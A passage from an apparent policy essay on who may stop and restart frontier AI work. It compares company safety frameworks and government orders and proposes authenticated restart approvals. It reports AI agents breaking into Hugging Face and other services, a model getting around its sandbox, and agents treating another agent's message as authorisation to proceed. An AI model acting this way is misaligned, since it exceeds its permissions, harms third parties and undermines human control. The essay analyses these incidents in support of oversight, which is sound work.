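Officials may also underestimate the harm of a mistaken stop, because the government loses much less from one than the company does. This is more likely if the two are already in a dispute. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. These events do not prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, but a published standard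 and published evidence would have made that suspicion easier to test. The bill would at least require a report to Congress on the reasons for each order.

A government order is most useful when a company does not want to stop. Anthropic's leaders thought Fable 5 was safe enough to keep running, so a rule for its on-duty staff would not have settled their disagreement with the government. An order is much less useful when harm spreads within hours, as it did at OpenAI on 19 July. Under the bill, a company would have 15 days to report such an incident.

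## Delegating the decision to continue or restart

The Commerce Department took about a day to stop Anthropic's models and 18 days to let them back. It makes sense for restarting to be harder. A company can usually lift a mistaken pause having lost only time, but a system it wrongly allows to continue may do something nobody can undo. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune, four other services, and stopping the agents afterwards did not reverse the exposure of the data they had read.

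Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is even harder to reverse, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. A developer can withdraw a model completely only while it controls every server the model runs on. *Deployment corrections* (2023) explores contingency plans for dangerous models already in use.

A go decision also needs more evidence than a stop decision. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, responders can pause an activity while knowing very little. Whoever restarts it has to predict how the system will behave, perhaps in situations nobody has seen yet.

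### When stopping does lasting harm

Suppose a hospital uses a model at night to pick out the most urgent brain scans. If the developer shuts the model down without warning, a patient with a haemorrhage may wait two hours longer for a doctor, and restarting the model in the morning won't help that patient. Interruptions can also harm companies defending themselves against hackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that its safety checks may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

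Such cases justify preparing for a stop, but not leaving a dangerous model running. If the hospital has an older model or a doctor ready to take over, the main losses from a mistaken stop are again time and money.

A long pause might also let a less careful rival get ahead. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a company holding back alone can lose ground. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits that none would pass without showing that its safeguards were adequate, but it has left open where the first limit should be and what a developer would have to do to pass it.

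OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, says OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. But OpenAI judges whether it has met these conditions, and if the other developer relaxed its safeguards again, OpenAI could relax its own again and still be more protective.

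The argument about rivals is weak for a two-week pause and stronger for a year-long one. It also depends on the rival being more dangerous, which any company can easily believe about its competitors.

### Who approves, and on what conditions

Company safety frameworks resemble predelegated instructions because they set in advance the conditions under which work may continue. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders assesses the model and its safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, and the group cannot block a decision. A board committee may review the decision, and the full board may reverse it.

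The framework has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets work resume once the company has written the standard, though other parts of the framework also require adequate safeguards to be in place.

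Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, was firmer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. That freedom is weaker than a duty, such as a unit commander's duty of self-defence under American rules of engagement.

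Under an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final judgement on whether a model was safely below a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a newer role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Since April, the trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval. This gives the trust influence over who checks the evidence, but not the power to stop a release.

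The conditions for stopping are more precise than the conditions for continuing. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI that doubles the pace of progress, fitting two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Even so, Anthropic had to clarify that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Measuring that progress is harder than defining it. In February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

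There is often no numerical threshold for continuing. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, an August 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, calls OpenAI's condition for ending a halt "completely circular", because the company had never published the Critical standard that its safeguards would have to meet. A search of company frameworks and the research literature, done for the post with Claude's help, found many numerical thresholds for when to act but none for when to resume. The one real exception was security against theft of a model's weights, for which Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use a five-level scale from RAND.

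Calling OpenAI's framework "circular" is a little harsh, because it defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and lists ways to test safeguards at the High level. But it does not specify how small the remaining risk must be, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether to restart based on the same test results.

The companies can also change the conditions, whereas Eisenhower's commanders could not rewrite their instructions. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on amendments. Some changes add safeguards, such as the trust's new role.

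### Should OpenAI have paused already?

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Within days, several safety advocates argued that the models had reached the Critical level and that OpenAI's framework therefore required a halt. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported their argument and the company's response.

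A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems without human help.
- It plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the framework, read plainly, covered the attack, since the model had worked alone over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the ones it used. The second test gives critics a better argument because it does not mention severity, but that argument depends on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target. OpenAI could also have replied that many agents had pooled their work, while the framework describes what a single model can do.

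OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the standard. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. It did not mention the research prototype that had carried out most of the attack.

An earlier dispute was also about wording. In February, critics said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards that its framework required for heavy internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework includes this condition in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards, so the text supported the critics' reading. The agents in July worked for days, which weakened OpenAI's defence for later models.

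Eisenhower's commanders also had to interpret loose words such as "major", but OpenAI had more to gain from a reading that avoided a halt, because a halt would have delayed its own products. There is also some doubt about who was doing the assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded the team responsible in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

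### How OpenAI restarted

OpenAI restarted its research in stages. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first stage, and its September post on Astra, the model it was preparing for release, describes the last.

| Time in 2026 | What OpenAI paused or held back | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the incident | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A limited, more secure way to execute code, then each workload as staff cleared it |
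| The two-week pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Work on security, monitoring and alignment |
| By 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many workloads involving Astra | Smaller training runs and tests under stricter controls |
| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The largest run |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The smaller runs let staff study a model's behaviour and test the new safeguards before risking the largest run, but they could not reveal everything, since a larger run may produce abilities that smaller ones lack. Some smaller runs were still waiting when the largest restarted, so OpenAI did not simply proceed from small to large. Clearing workloads one by one let staff consider how secure each was, as well as how big.

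On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The largest run, for future versions of Astra, had restarted four days earlier. Outsiders therefore learned of the rating only after the most important restart, too late to question whether the conditions for it were strict enough.

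OpenAI did publish some evidence. It took the hardest tasks from the test behind the July attack and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, and the next failure may be different.

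An earlier restart shows why approval should specify what it covers. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model after the model got around its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Staff replayed a small set of past cases with new monitoring, judged that everything the monitors missed was minor, and restored limited access. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* points out that those safeguards were switched off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Approval based on a safeguard should lapse wherever someone turns the safeguard off.

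### One approval or two

Local teams have a good case for restarting some work themselves. They know the system best, and most alarms will probably be false. A slow restart process can also discourage people from stopping. An engineer who knows that three executives must approve a restart may hesitate to order a pause, because a false alarm could halt work for days.

OpenAI lets customers make some restart decisions. If a monitor pauses an Astra task in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user may be able to review the action before continuing. The user knows the purpose of the task, which can help them recognize a false alarm. But users may approve almost anything to finish their work, and the harm may fall on somebody else. When software calls the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops without offering this review.

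OpenAI's experience in July supports requiring a second approval for restarts after a real incident. Its staff repaired the package store and resumed testing within days, before anyone in charge understood how the agents had been using it. By 8 July agents were back on the internet. A second approver who asked how the agents had got out and whether they could do it again might have delayed the restart. An approver who had read only the repair team's report would probably have agreed with it, much as Vincennes's superiors agreed with its captain.

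A second approval is worth waiting for as long as the delay does less harm than the review is expected to prevent. Suppose one proposed restart in ten is unsafe and the local team wrongly approves a fifth of those. If an unsafe restart does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm per proposal is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 20 units. A second reviewer who catches half of the team's mistakes prevents 10 units of that expected harm. If each idle day does 10 units of harm, the review is worth waiting up to a day for. A reviewer who sees only the team's own evidence and catches a tenth of its mistakes justifies a wait of less than five hours. But if an unsafe restart would do 10,000 units of harm, as it might for an irreversible release, the reviewer who catches half is worth waiting up to ten days for.

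In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on who could stop a run or approve restarting it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. Another employee writes a "dissent report" looking for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the argument, and each has a veto. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice.

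Giving each reviewer a veto is a big change from an advisory group that cannot block anything, and makes the reviewers what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy. If three reviewers each independently approve 20 per cent of unsafe runs and 90 per cent of safe ones, all three will approve fewer than 1 per cent of the unsafe runs but only 73 per cent of the safe ones. But they will not be independent if they all rely on the training team's account, so the dissent report may matter more than the number of vetoes.

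The full procedure would be excessive after a false alarm. A responder who has shown that the reported event never happened could restart the run alone and record the evidence. If the event did happen, or nobody can explain the alarm, someone outside the project should also have to approve the restart.

### Checking who gave the order

During the July incident, some agents treated a message from another agent as authorisation to proceed. A company can accept a stop order from almost anyone, because a forged one usually only wastes some time. A forged order to proceed, however, could undo a pause that people had good reason to impose.

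Approval to restart should therefore go through a channel that the AI system cannot write to, and the software that controls the run should verify who sent it. The approval should name the run and the safeguards it depends on, and should expire, so that nobody can reuse an old approval for a different run. As with nuclear orders, authentication cannot show that the person who gave the approval was right, so the second approver needs their own evidence.
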